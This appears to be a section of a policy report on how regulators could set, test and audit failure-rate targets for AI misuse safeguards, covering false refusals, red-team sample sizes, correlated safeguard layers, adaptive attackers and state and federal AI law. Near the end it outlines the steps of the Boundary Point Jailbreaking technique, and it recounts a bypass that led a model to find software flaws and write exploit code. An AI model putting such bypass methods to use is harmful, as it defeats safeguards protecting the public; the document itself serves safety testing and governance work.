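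If the classifier cannot distinguish virologists from attackers who imitate them, the developer can meet a ceiling on false refusals only by answering more virology requests from everyone, including the attackers. For topics like this, an authority might have to choose between the ceiling and the missed-harm target, unless the developer can find out who is asking.

### Different targets for verified users

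User verification programmes provide this information. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for security professionals, who get looser classifiers once Anthropic approves them. The models open to everyone still block most cybersecurity work. A second programme covers the life sciences. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted users can apply for the company's newest restricted model through either programme.

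Verifying users can change whether a system should answer the same request. Suppose 1 in 1,000 anonymous requests for help with a certain molecular design is harmful, a missed harm costs $1 million, and a false refusal costs $10. Answering costs $1,000 on average, so the system should refuse. Among verified researchers, perhaps only 1 in 100,000 such requests is harmful, and a false refusal costs $100 because it delays real work. Answering then costs $10 on average, less than a false refusal, so the system should help.

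ASCE's risk categories similarly set different targets for different buildings based on the consequences of failure, but user categories would also have to reflect how likely someone is to cause harm. An authority could set a low ceiling on false refusals for verified biologists and a higher one for anonymous users asking about the same subjects. It would also need a missed-harm target for attackers who steal verified accounts or obtain them by fraud.

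Professional status is an imperfect guide to intentions. The people in the cases Anthropic published in September were scientists, and CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the company blocked them. An expert can also do more with dangerous help than a novice can. If a missed harm by a verified researcher cost $20 million instead of $1 million, answering the request would cost $200 on average, and refusing would again be cheaper. Developers therefore have good reason to keep monitoring verified users.

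Verification also creates refusals that request statistics leave out. When Fable 5.1 launched, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, although Anthropic said it was working to extend access abroad. A virologist in Brazil with a legitimate project could not use it, nor could a student with no institution to vouch for them. If such people stop asking, the measured false refusal rate goes down. An authority would need to count wrongly rejected applicants as well as blocked requests, and to survey people in the affected professions about work they no longer bring to the system.

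## Testing whether a safeguard meets its target

A developer can measure false refusals far more easily than missed harms. If a system wrongly refuses 0.1% of requests, a random sample of 100,000 requests will contain about 100 false refusals, usually between 80 and 120. Reviewers can find them by reading only the requests that the system blocked, though they may disagree about whether some refusals were wrong, such as those involving professional virology.

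Reviewing a sample of the requests that the system answered may not reveal the harmful ones it missed. If one in a million answered requests is harmful, a random sample of 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing one, and the reviewer may miss it just as the classifier did. Testers therefore have to attack the system themselves. What they can conclude depends on how many attacks they make and how closely these resemble real ones.

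### How many tests a target needs

If a safeguard misses a share p of harmful requests, the chance that n independent tests produce no miss is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so n tests without a miss show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a miss, and showing that it is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million. If one test produces a miss, showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 tests in total.

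Cunningham and colleagues reported one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system they tested. The same calculation gives a 95% upper limit of about 24 per million attempts.

A developer can test a target for misses per request by having a computer send millions of requests. A target for a specified attacker is much harder to test, because each trial is a whole attack by one person.

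| Highest accepted chance of success | Testers needed if none succeeds | Testers needed if one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |

If each tester gets a month, testing against the 5% target takes about five person-years of work, and testing against the 0.1% target takes about 250. Small trials leave the true success rate very uncertain. If two of ten testers succeed, it could be anywhere from roughly 3% to 56%.

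A small test also fails many good safeguards. Suppose each tester has a 1% chance of defeating the safeguard, one-fifth of a 5% target. The chance that none of 59 testers succeeds is only 55%, so the safeguard would fail almost half the time. A larger test is fairer. With 93 testers and one permitted success, the same safeguard would pass 76% of the time.

### The limits of testing software

Software engineers had this problem long before AI developers did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. If engineers ran one copy continuously, they would wait over a million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

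Fixing faults during the test doesn't shorten it enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers had removed one fault, and on 0.08% after they had removed six. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation requirement after 23 fixes, but the later faults would cause failures so rarely that finding the last of the 23 would take about 340,000 years.

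Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by considering a person who knows only that a program has run for t hours without failing. That person should believe the program has an even chance of running for another t hours. A thousand hours without failure therefore supports an expectation of roughly another thousand, far short of a billion.

Targets for misuse safeguards would be much looser than one in a billion, so checking them would not take an impractical number of tests. Two other problems that Littlewood and Strigini describe still apply. Test results predict failures in use only if the test inputs are statistically similar to the real ones, and nobody has a representative sample of future attacks. A repair can also introduce a fault worse than the one it fixes, so a developer that retrains its classifiers every day must either repeat the tests or find another reason to believe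 that the latest version is no weaker.

By 2011, faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical. In their follow-up that year, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini argued that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the program that judges the results is correct. With a grader that misses 24% of harmful answers, as FAR.AI's did, 30,000 tests without a recorded miss would support an upper limit on the failure probability of about 1 in 7,600 instead of 1 in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini also argued that no single limit on what testing can show applies to all software. How much an engineer can claim, and how confidently, depends on the system and the available evidence.

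### Measuring load and strength instead

Structural engineers establish small failure probabilities by breaking a sample of beams to learn how strength varies, measuring loads separately, and calculating the probability from the two. This takes far fewer beams than direct testing, which would require about 15,000 similar beams with no failures to confirm a failure probability of 2 in 10,000.

For a safeguard, strength could correspond to the time it takes to get past it, and load to the time an attacker is willing to spend. The first can be estimated by timing testers, as Clymer and colleagues propose, but the second would have to come from experts or records of past attackers.

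Suppose testers need a median of 40 hours to break a safeguard, attackers give up after a median of 5, and both times follow lognormal distributions in which about two-thirds of the values lie within a factor of 2.7 of the median. The formula for β then gives 1.5, and about 7% of attackers would persist long enough to succeed. Doubling the testers' median to 80 hours lowers this to 2.5%. Lowering it to 1 in 1,000 would require a median of about 400 hours. Safeguards need such large margins because people's skill and patience vary far more than the strength of steel does.

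Trials with a few dozen testers could supply the strength half of this calculation. But the method works for beams partly because a slightly larger load has a slightly larger effect. Littlewood and Strigini point out that designing a structure for more stress than it will meet makes it safe only if this continuity holds and engineers know what the stress is. Software normally meets neither condition. It fails on particular combinations of inputs, which may look no harder than the ones it handles correctly.

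Language models show the same lack of continuity. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model reword 309 harmful requests without trying to disguise them. The new versions generally meant the same as the originals, yet the chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request it rose from about 1 in a million to 19%, so a tester who tried only the original wording would have concluded that the model was safe.

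Measurements of a safeguard's strength also go out of date as soon as someone publishes a working jailbreak.

### Forecasting rare answers from smaller samples

Engineers who design for snow extrapolate from a few decades of records to loads that occur once in many centuries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) similarly tried to predict how an AI model would respond to 100,000 misuse attempts after testing it on 1,000 or fewer.

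Their method relies on the variation in a model's answers to the same prompt. A prompt that gets a refusal in one test may still have a small probability of getting a harmful answer. Testers can measure that probability for each prompt, even if no harmful answer has appeared, and see how the highest probabilities grow as they add prompts. Jones and colleagues found that the negative logarithm of the highest probability tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

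Suppose the most dangerous prompt in a typical set of 100 has a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, and the most dangerous in a typical set of 1,000 has a 1 in 1,100 chance. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are about 10 and 7, so making the set ten times larger multiplies the negative logarithm by 0.7. The forecast applies the same factor to each further tenfold increase.

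| Number of prompts | Negative logarithm | Chance for the most dangerous prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 7 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4.9 | 0.7% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.4 | 3.2% |

Jones and colleagues fitted the trend to the ten highest probabilities in each test set. They generated up to 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they made forecasts and compared them with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating thousands of answers.

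The forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a lognormal curve to all the prompts. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They correctly predicted, in 75% of cases, whether any prompt would work more than half the time.

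These results are useful but too imprecise to certify a target on their own. When the forecast is 1 in 1,000, the true rate could easily be 1 in 100. The method has also been accurate only for sets of prompts up to a thousand times the size of the test sets, whereas popular AI systems receive billions of requests. Most importantly, the test prompts and the later ones came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model, and leave this to further work.

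To measure each prompt with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues altered a copy of the model so that it gave harmful answers more often, then corrected for the alteration. If the altered copy gives a certain answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of one. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

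They also showed that testing each prompt only once can miss most of the requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B, one of their five small open models, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 plainly worded requests when they asked each one once. When they asked each one 10,000 times, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious model, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

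The method requires access to the model's internal workings, so outside testers could use it only with the developer's cooperation. Angell and colleagues tested it on single questions put to models that don't reason before answering. They used another AI model to judge which answers were harmful, so its mistakes carry over into the estimates.

### When layers fail together

Combining several safeguards seems to make low failure rates easier to test. If two safeguards each miss 1% of harmful requests and their errors are independent, both will miss the same request only once in 10,000. A developer could then test each safeguard on a few hundred requests and multiply the two miss rates.

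The multiplication fails if some errors share a cause. For instance, two classifiers trained on the same examples may miss the same requests. The table shows how often all the layers miss a request if each layer misses 1% of requests and some share of those misses is common to every layer.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
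| 1% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |

When a tenth of the misses share a cause, two layers together miss about 1 request in 1,000, and the third adds almost nothing.

Layers can fail together even if different people build them separately. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who obtained 27 separately written versions of a program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

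Suppose 2% of harmful requests are well disguised. Each of two layers misses half of these and catches everything else, so each misses 1% of harmful requests overall. On any one disguised request, the layers err independently, so both miss it a quarter of the time. Together they miss 1 in 200 harmful requests, not the 1 in 10,000 we would get by multiplying their overall miss rates. If attackers learn to disguise every request this well, both layers will miss 1 in 4.

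An attacker's skill can also act as a shared cause, because someone who is good at the first stage of a cyberattack is probably good at the others. Suppose an attack has five stages, and half of all attackers have a 90% chance of succeeding at each stage while the other half have a 30% chance. Raising the average chance of 60% to the fifth power gives about 8%, but the true average success rate is about 30%. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their cybercrime model neglects correlation between stages, which may partly explain why their stage-by-stage estimate was so far below the test result.

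Butler and Finelli argue that testing cannot prove independence for extremely reliable systems, because joint failures are too rare to see. If two programs fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing will probably show no joint failures, even if that rate is hundreds of times higher than independence would imply. AI safeguards fail often enough that independence is easier to test. In a test with 30,000 harmful requests, two layers that each miss 1% would each miss about 300. Both would miss about three of the same requests if their failures were independent, but about 32 if a common cause produced a tenth of each layer's misses. The developer should therefore test the layers together and report the joint result, which applies only to the kinds of attack in the test.

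Layers that use different information are less likely to fail together. An identity check does not read the request, so wording that deceives two classifiers has no effect on it. An authority could also limit how low a failure probability a developer can claim for software alone. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that never allowed engineers to assume a failure probability lower than 1 in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. If a plant needed a lower probability, separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection.

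### Attackers who choose the weakest point

Every method so far works only if future attacks resemble the tests. But attackers look for whatever the testers overlooked, and they tell each other what works. A year without a successful attack may mean only that nobody has found the weak point yet.

Risk analysts had a similar dispute after the September 2001 attacks, when the US Department of Homeland Security began to calculate terrorism risk as threat (the probability of an attack) × vulnerability (its chance of success) × consequence (the resulting damage). Estimates of expected harm from AI misuse multiply the same quantities, except that the number of attempts replaces the probability of an attack.

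In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, Cox (2008) objected that the three factors are correlated and that intelligent opponents adapt to the defence. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) described several ways such calculations can go wrong.

An estimate of which attacks are most likely can become wrong because attackers learn of it. They may avoid the attacks ranked most likely and choose another, in which case the top-ranked attacks would have a probability of zero. Earthquake hazard maps don't have this problem because earthquakes don't respond to them.

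Attackers can also do research before they decide. In one of Brown and Cox's examples, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has 60%, and either would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000 or the deaths from each to 200,000. If the attacker has to choose without knowing more, B is more attractive, so it makes sense to defend only against B. If the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't, defending against both plans saves 576,000 lives on average, while defending only against B saves 540,000. An attacker who can easily try out an AI system before committing to a plan has this kind of advantage.

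Past success rates can even point in the wrong direction. Brown and Cox illustrate this with invented records of two kinds of attack.

| | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Other attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B is easier than A for both groups, and A looks easier in the bottom row only because skilled attackers usually chose it. A defender who sees only that row would strengthen the defences against A. If better defences drive everyone from A to B, each group's success rate will roughly double. An AI developer that keeps records of past misuse by subject could make the same mistake, since it rarely knows how skilled each user was.

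The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) concluded that the formula's division of risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence is suitable, and that some of the department's tools were adequate in principle if analysts applied them well. Cox also keeps the calculation of consequences, but has the defender work out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then pick the defence that leaves the least damage. When the defender doesn't know what the attacker knows, Brown and Cox recommend the choice with the smallest expected loss in the worst plausible case.

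The objection most weakens estimates of how many attacks will occur each year, because that number depends on the safeguards, on competing systems and on what other attackers have published. It also weakens miss rates measured on a fixed list of requests. Suppose three ways of attacking a system succeed 0.1%, 0.5% and 20% of the time. The average is about 7%, but an attacker who knows all three will choose the one that succeeds 20% of the time.

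The objection applies less to a target set for a specified attacker, because that target does not depend on how often attacks happen. The tester can also choose the method, as a real attacker would, so the result reflects the weakest point the tester could find, though the tester may have missed a weaker one.

### Testers stronger than the expected attacker

One reply to the objection is to make the *red team*, the group whose job is to break the safeguards, more skilled than the attackers it represents. Clymer and colleagues require the team's members to be more competent on average than individual novice attackers, to have at least the same resources, and to have strong incentives to succeed. This is like testing a new bridge with more weight than it should ever carry.

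In Clymer and colleagues' test design, the developer tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds the time an attacker would need to get another. It doesn't actually ban them, because that would interrupt the search. A separate team measures the time needed to replace an account by trying to get around the identity checks. Some ways of doing this are illegal, so for these the developer has to rely on expert judgement.

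Tests by a strong team of testers provide good evidence if attackers differ from the team only in having less skill, but weaker evidence if success depends on luck or an unusual idea, because real attackers may greatly outnumber the testers. Suppose each of 10,000 attackers has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a universal jailbreak. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is 63%, while a team of 50 testers who are each ten times as likely to succeed has only a 5% chance.

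Paying the public for discoveries brings in more people with more varied ideas. Clymer and colleagues' imagined developer does this and also buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls below what a novice might pay. A low price would be evidence that the safeguards are weaker than the red team's results suggest.

Very strong testing teams, such as the UK AI Security Institute's, nearly always defeat the safeguard, so a pass or fail result would be the same for nearly every developer. The useful measurement is how long the team took. To estimate a weaker attacker's chance of success from that time, a developer needs a model of how skill affects speed, which it could check by running the same test with novices.

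### Continuous testing and targets that expire

A second reply is to keep testing after release and try to find each weakness before an attacker does. If testers and attackers search equally hard and in the same places, the testers find a given weakness first half the time. If the testers search nine times as much, they find it first 90% of the time. With ten weaknesses, they would still have only a 35% chance of finding all ten first.

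Continuous testing gives better protection when the developer can also see the attackers' attempts. Jones and colleagues suggest applying their forecast to live traffic. The developer could use the highest probability of a harmful answer among recent prompts to judge how close the system is to failing, and the trend in that probability to estimate roughly how much longer the system could run at low risk. Because the data come from actual users, they would reflect at least some of the ways attackers adapt.

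The third reply is to give every result an expiry date. A developer would claim that a specified attacker has at most a 5% chance of success this month, given the methods known now, and the claim would lapse unless new tests renewed it. Clymer and colleagues' estimate similarly has to hold only for the month the developer needs to respond. One reason for such limits is that, as Wisakanto and colleagues note, retraining and new releases can change how an AI system makes decisions. An average time between failures is not very informative for a system that changes so often.

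To renew a 5% monthly limit on the chance of success using only new results, a developer would need 59 month-long trials without a success. It could instead test ten people a month and count the last six months together, which gives 60 trials. This cuts the number of new trials each month by about five-sixths, but it assumes that the older results still apply. If a new jailbreak raised the true chance of success to 50%, at least one of the ten new testers would almost certainly succeed. If it rose only to 10%, there would be about a 35% chance that none of the ten succeeded, and the developer would go on claiming 5%.

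Some events should therefore make a claim expire early, such as the release of a new model, a major change to the classifiers or the publication of a working jailbreak. Even then, expiry helps mainly against slow attacks, because an attacker who needs only a few answers could get them before the developer runs the next test.

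## Who would set the targets and audit them

On June 12, 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one Anthropic model released three days earlier. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. No rule set how serious a bypass had to be before the government should step in, or how often a safeguard was allowed to fail.

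The Commerce Department used an export control, which also covered foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a retrained classifier that blocked the reported technique.

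Anthropic argues that the bypass added almost no danger. The bypass had led Fable 5 to find several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. In Anthropic's tests, older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the exploit code, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

The government gave fewer details. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, quotes the administration as saying the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic replied that it had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. CNAS adds that researchers at several other companies had also broken the safeguards, and that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. Anthropic maintains that it moved quickly. The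 severity of the jailbreak was still in dispute when CNAS published on June 26.

Even the Commerce Department's own experts may have disagreed. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, the testers agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.

Most models have a known bypass, and even a strong safeguard can have one, so a bypass alone is a poor reason for a government to withdraw a model. CNAS notes that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Anthropic reported this itself when it released the model.

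If there had been a target for a specified attacker, officials could have asked whether the Amazon report showed that such an attacker's chance of success was above the limit. One success by a team of experts would have been weak evidence about novices. The definition of a missed harm would also have settled in advance whether finding software flaws counted and which other tools to compare the model with. Neither the target nor the definition would have made the government share its evidence.

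CNAS proposes a standing process run by CAISI and the National Security Agency. They would reproduce each reported attack, try it on other models, judge its severity and choose a response, from a simple fix to cutting off public access. Officials could have used such a process to check for themselves what Anthropic claimed about weaker models. CNAS does not suggest how much risk should trigger each response.

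### What the law requires

Three American states have passed laws on the safety of the most advanced AI models. The news site The Paypers summarised them in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), and the law firm Morrison Foerster described the Illinois law in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

| Law | In force | Main requirements for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
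| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From January 2027 | Similar duties, with an independent audit every year from 2028 |

None of these requirements limits missed harms or false refusals to a stated rate. The numbers in SB 53 describe the size of a catastrophe: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that a bill proposed by Anthropic uses similar figures, 50 deaths or $1 billion. Such figures determine which dangers a law covers without limiting how likely those dangers may be.

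The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Safety and Security chapter of a code of practice details one way to comply with these duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Developers who sign the code define their own measurable levels of risk, add a safety margin and justify accepting whatever risk remains. The code does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

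METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample safety framework (2025) based mainly on the European code and partly on SB 53. The sample leaves some sections for the developer to fill in, and METR does not believe it reduces risks to acceptable levels.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. It has stronger powers than most building officials, but it has no published target failure probability to apply.

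An auditor who checks a company's conduct against its own framework can find broken promises, but a company that promised little could pass while a safer one that promised more failed. The same problem would arise if builders wrote their own building codes and inspectors checked only whether they had followed them.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety. The first is that nobody has defined acceptable harms or risk thresholds, and another is that nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims. The AI Security Institute depends on developers' voluntary cooperation and is not a regulator. The committee thinks the government should decide which risks society accepts and answer to Parliament for the decision.

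### Who could set the number

Many American proposals would also take the decision away from developers. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged the Senate to let the government set binding standards and to require independent audits. *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (Stiffler, 2026) describes a plan for mandatory standards and continuous independent testing. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a narrower bill that would introduce audits and transparency reports.

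California went further in November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents recommendations for the state to set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and use. Two recently signed laws prepare for this. SB 813 creates a framework for organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

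An unsigned national proposal from the same month, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, is closer to a building code. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would together define hazard levels and the safeguards for each level. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. The agencies would have six months to publish the levels and safeguards, after testing them against real incidents.

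The proposal would also place federal examiners inside the companies, as bank and nuclear regulators do. They would have full access to the models and would check during development whether the safeguards match the hazard level. An ordinary building inspector has much less access to the designer's work.

Six months is very short. ASCE took about thirty years to move from unofficial reliability targets to published ones, and its engineers had far more data. In six months, the agencies could probably sort models into levels and list the safeguards required at each, but they could hardly calculate how often those safeguards would fail.

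FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, available since July 2026, is a set of common attacks that a model should resist. Version 1.0 covers a base set of popular jailbreak techniques and ways of combining them. The standard resembles a design load more than a rule prescribing wall thickness, because developers may choose their own defences. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could make meeting the standard a condition for buying AI systems.

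Unlike a design load, the standard is not based on a target failure probability, so a government that adopted it would not know the remaining risk. FAR.AI also tests models for several developers before release. Like the trade associations on American code committees, it has useful knowledge and an interest in the result.

AI regulation could divide the work between expert committees and elected governments, as building codes do. Experts could estimate how much harm would occur under each of several possible targets and how much each would burden legitimate users. A legislature or a minister could then choose a target.

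Each state can adopt its own version of a building code because a building stays in one place, but an AI model is available in every state at once. If Illinois accepted a 5% chance of success for a specified attacker and New York only 1%, an attacker in New York could pretend to be in Illinois, so developers would probably have to meet the strictest target everywhere. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a related dispute over whether a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, should override state laws on advanced models.

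### The evidence an auditor would need

If a government set limits on a specified attacker's chance of success and on false refusals, an auditor would need at least five kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | How the auditor could get it | Closest counterpart in structures |
|---|---|---|
| Identity-check errors | Try to obtain verified accounts with false credentials, and review wrongly rejected applicants | Checking whether heavy lorries obey a bridge's weight limit |
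| Monitoring misses | Plant harmful conversations in ordinary traffic and count those that the monitors miss | Testing whether inspectors notice known defects |
| Bypass tests | Pay people at least as skilled as the specified attacker to attack the whole system | Loading a beam until it breaks |
| False refusals by user group | Review samples of requests from virologists, security testers and others separately | Measuring how much each floor vibrates |
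| Response times | Record the time from each report of a bypass to a working fix | Recording how quickly an owner repairs a dangerous joint |

The first three have to fit together. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of specified attackers obtain a verified account, and 40% of those get past the account's looser safeguards. The other 95% face the ordinary safeguards, and 4% of them succeed. The overall success rate is 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 4%, or 5.8%, which exceeds a limit of 5%. An auditor who tested only the ordinary safeguards would have measured 4%, which is within the limit.

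Monitoring could bring the total back under the limit. If it stops half of the successful attackers before they get usable help, 2.9% remain. But people who can deceive a classifier may also be good at avoiding monitors. If monitoring stops only a tenth of them, 5.2% remain, which is over the limit. The auditor should therefore follow the same attackers through every layer.

Auditors need to sample refusals separately for each user group because a low average can hide a high false refusal rate in a small group. The virologists, for example, had a 25% false refusal rate when the average was 0.1%. A random sample of 1,000 requests from all users would contain about one false refusal, while a sample of 1,000 from virologists would contain about 250.

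The average response time can also be short even when some responses are slow. If a developer fixes 19 bypasses in two days each and one in 60 days, the average is less than five days, but an attacker would have had two months to use that one bypass. If the safety case assumes a response within one month, the auditor needs the longest response time as well as the average.

Developers hold most of this evidence, and some of their contracts keep it private. Gleave and his co-author Rich Barton-Cooper describe programmes in which Anthropic and OpenAI pay for jailbreaks related to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Participants may not disclose what they found without the company's consent, and Anthropic's terms apply even after it has fixed the problem. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks does not require a non-disclosure agreement.

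Companies never record some reports in a useful form. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. An auditor should start timing a company's response when a report arrives, even if the company never acknowledges it.

Gleave and Barton-Cooper want an independent clearinghouse to receive such reports, grade them, inform every affected developer and publish how long each takes to fix its models. Computer security has had a similar organisation, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988. A clearinghouse would give the auditor a record that the developer could not edit.

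Developers may also avoid recording known weaknesses, because the records could help a plaintiff in a later negligence suit. The hazard-scale proposal would counter this, at least for defence work, by making companies liable if they knowingly conceal serious risks. Without such a rule, an audit that relies on company records could favour companies that keep fewer of them.

### Which steps are missing

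Set beside the procedure for an ordinary American building, the one for misuse safeguards has gaps at both ends.

| Step | Building | Misuse safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the accepted failure probability | An ASCE committee, which publishes it | Nobody |
| Turn it into rules | Committees for loads and for each material | FAR.AI has listed common attacks, without a probability behind the list |
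| Make the rules binding | State and local governments | Governments mostly hold developers to frameworks that the developers wrote |
| Approve the design | A building official, before construction | Government testers see some models before release if the developer agrees |
| Check the result | Independent inspectors | Independent auditors, in Illinois from 2028 |
| Revise the target | ASCE, in a new edition about every six years | Nobody |

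The middle steps are further along, but few people are qualified to carry them out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposed federal framework that relies on third-party audits and evaluations of severe risks. It found that neither the evaluation methods nor a body of certified assessors existed yet, and it estimates that both will take several years to build. If Illinois's audits begin before then, auditors will have to rely heavily on the methods developers already use.

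The last step, revising the target, is hard because a single failure does not prove that the target was wrong. Suppose an authority accepts a 5% chance of success per attacker, and ten specified attackers try each year. If the safeguard exactly meets the target, there is a 40% chance of at least one success in a year. Three or more successes in a year would occur only about once in 87 years, so if that happened, the authority would have good reason to conclude that the safeguard was worse than claimed or that more people were attacking it.

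In the first case, the developer has to fix the safeguard. In the second, the authority may have to lower the limit, because the same 5% now leads to more harm. Somebody has to investigate which case occurred, and neither the developer nor the authority is well placed to do so. In American aviation, a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents and recommends changes, and the FAA decides whether to change its rules.

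Stopping a dangerous system needs to be much faster than revising a target. A building official can close an unsafe building the same day without waiting for a new edition of the code. California's recommendations would give the state a similar power to order an immediate shutdown, and the British committee lists the lack of such a power among the ten gaps it identifies. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law instead, which restricted people by nationality even though the bypass worked for anyone.

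The six-year cycle of ASCE 7 would also be too slow, because a new kind of jailbreak can spread in a day. An authority could revise the list of attacks every few months and the accepted failure probability much less often, since society's tolerance for harm changes more slowly than attackers' methods. CNAS has suggested monthly meetings between developers and the government to compare attacks and defences, which would suit updating the list of attacks.

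### Would targets help attackers or lower standards?

Publishing a target might show attackers where to look, mainly through its description of the attacker. If the tests cover English and Spanish, for example, an attacker will try another language, such as Finnish. The probability itself reveals little, because knowing that a novice with $1,000 should have at most a 5% chance of success brings no one closer to a jailbreak.

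Nuclear regulators deal with this by publishing general rules but keeping the detailed design basis threat secret. FAR.AI similarly held back some of its attacks when it published its results. An authority could publish the target, the general type of attacker and whether each system passed, but keep the test prompts and unfixed weaknesses confidential.

Attackers can also learn a great deal without any publication. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute developed a method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which requires only the system's own responses. As CNAS describes it, the attacker starts with a batch of harmful prompts that the system refuses, then distorts the text at random until some get through. The attacker keeps changing the attack text to raise the share that gets through while removing the distortion, until the prompts work undistorted.

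Secrecy also has a drawback. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported in October that the administration had still not published its AI framework. The nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued to obtain it, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. If the target itself were secret, outsiders could not tell whether the government had applied the same limit to every company.

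A more serious worry is that developers might game the tests. A safeguard that misses half of all disguised requests can score very well on a test set of mostly plain ones, so the developer must not choose the set. The developer should not see the prompts in advance either. The prompts pass through its systems during the test, and it could train its classifiers on them afterwards, so the auditor needs new prompts each time.

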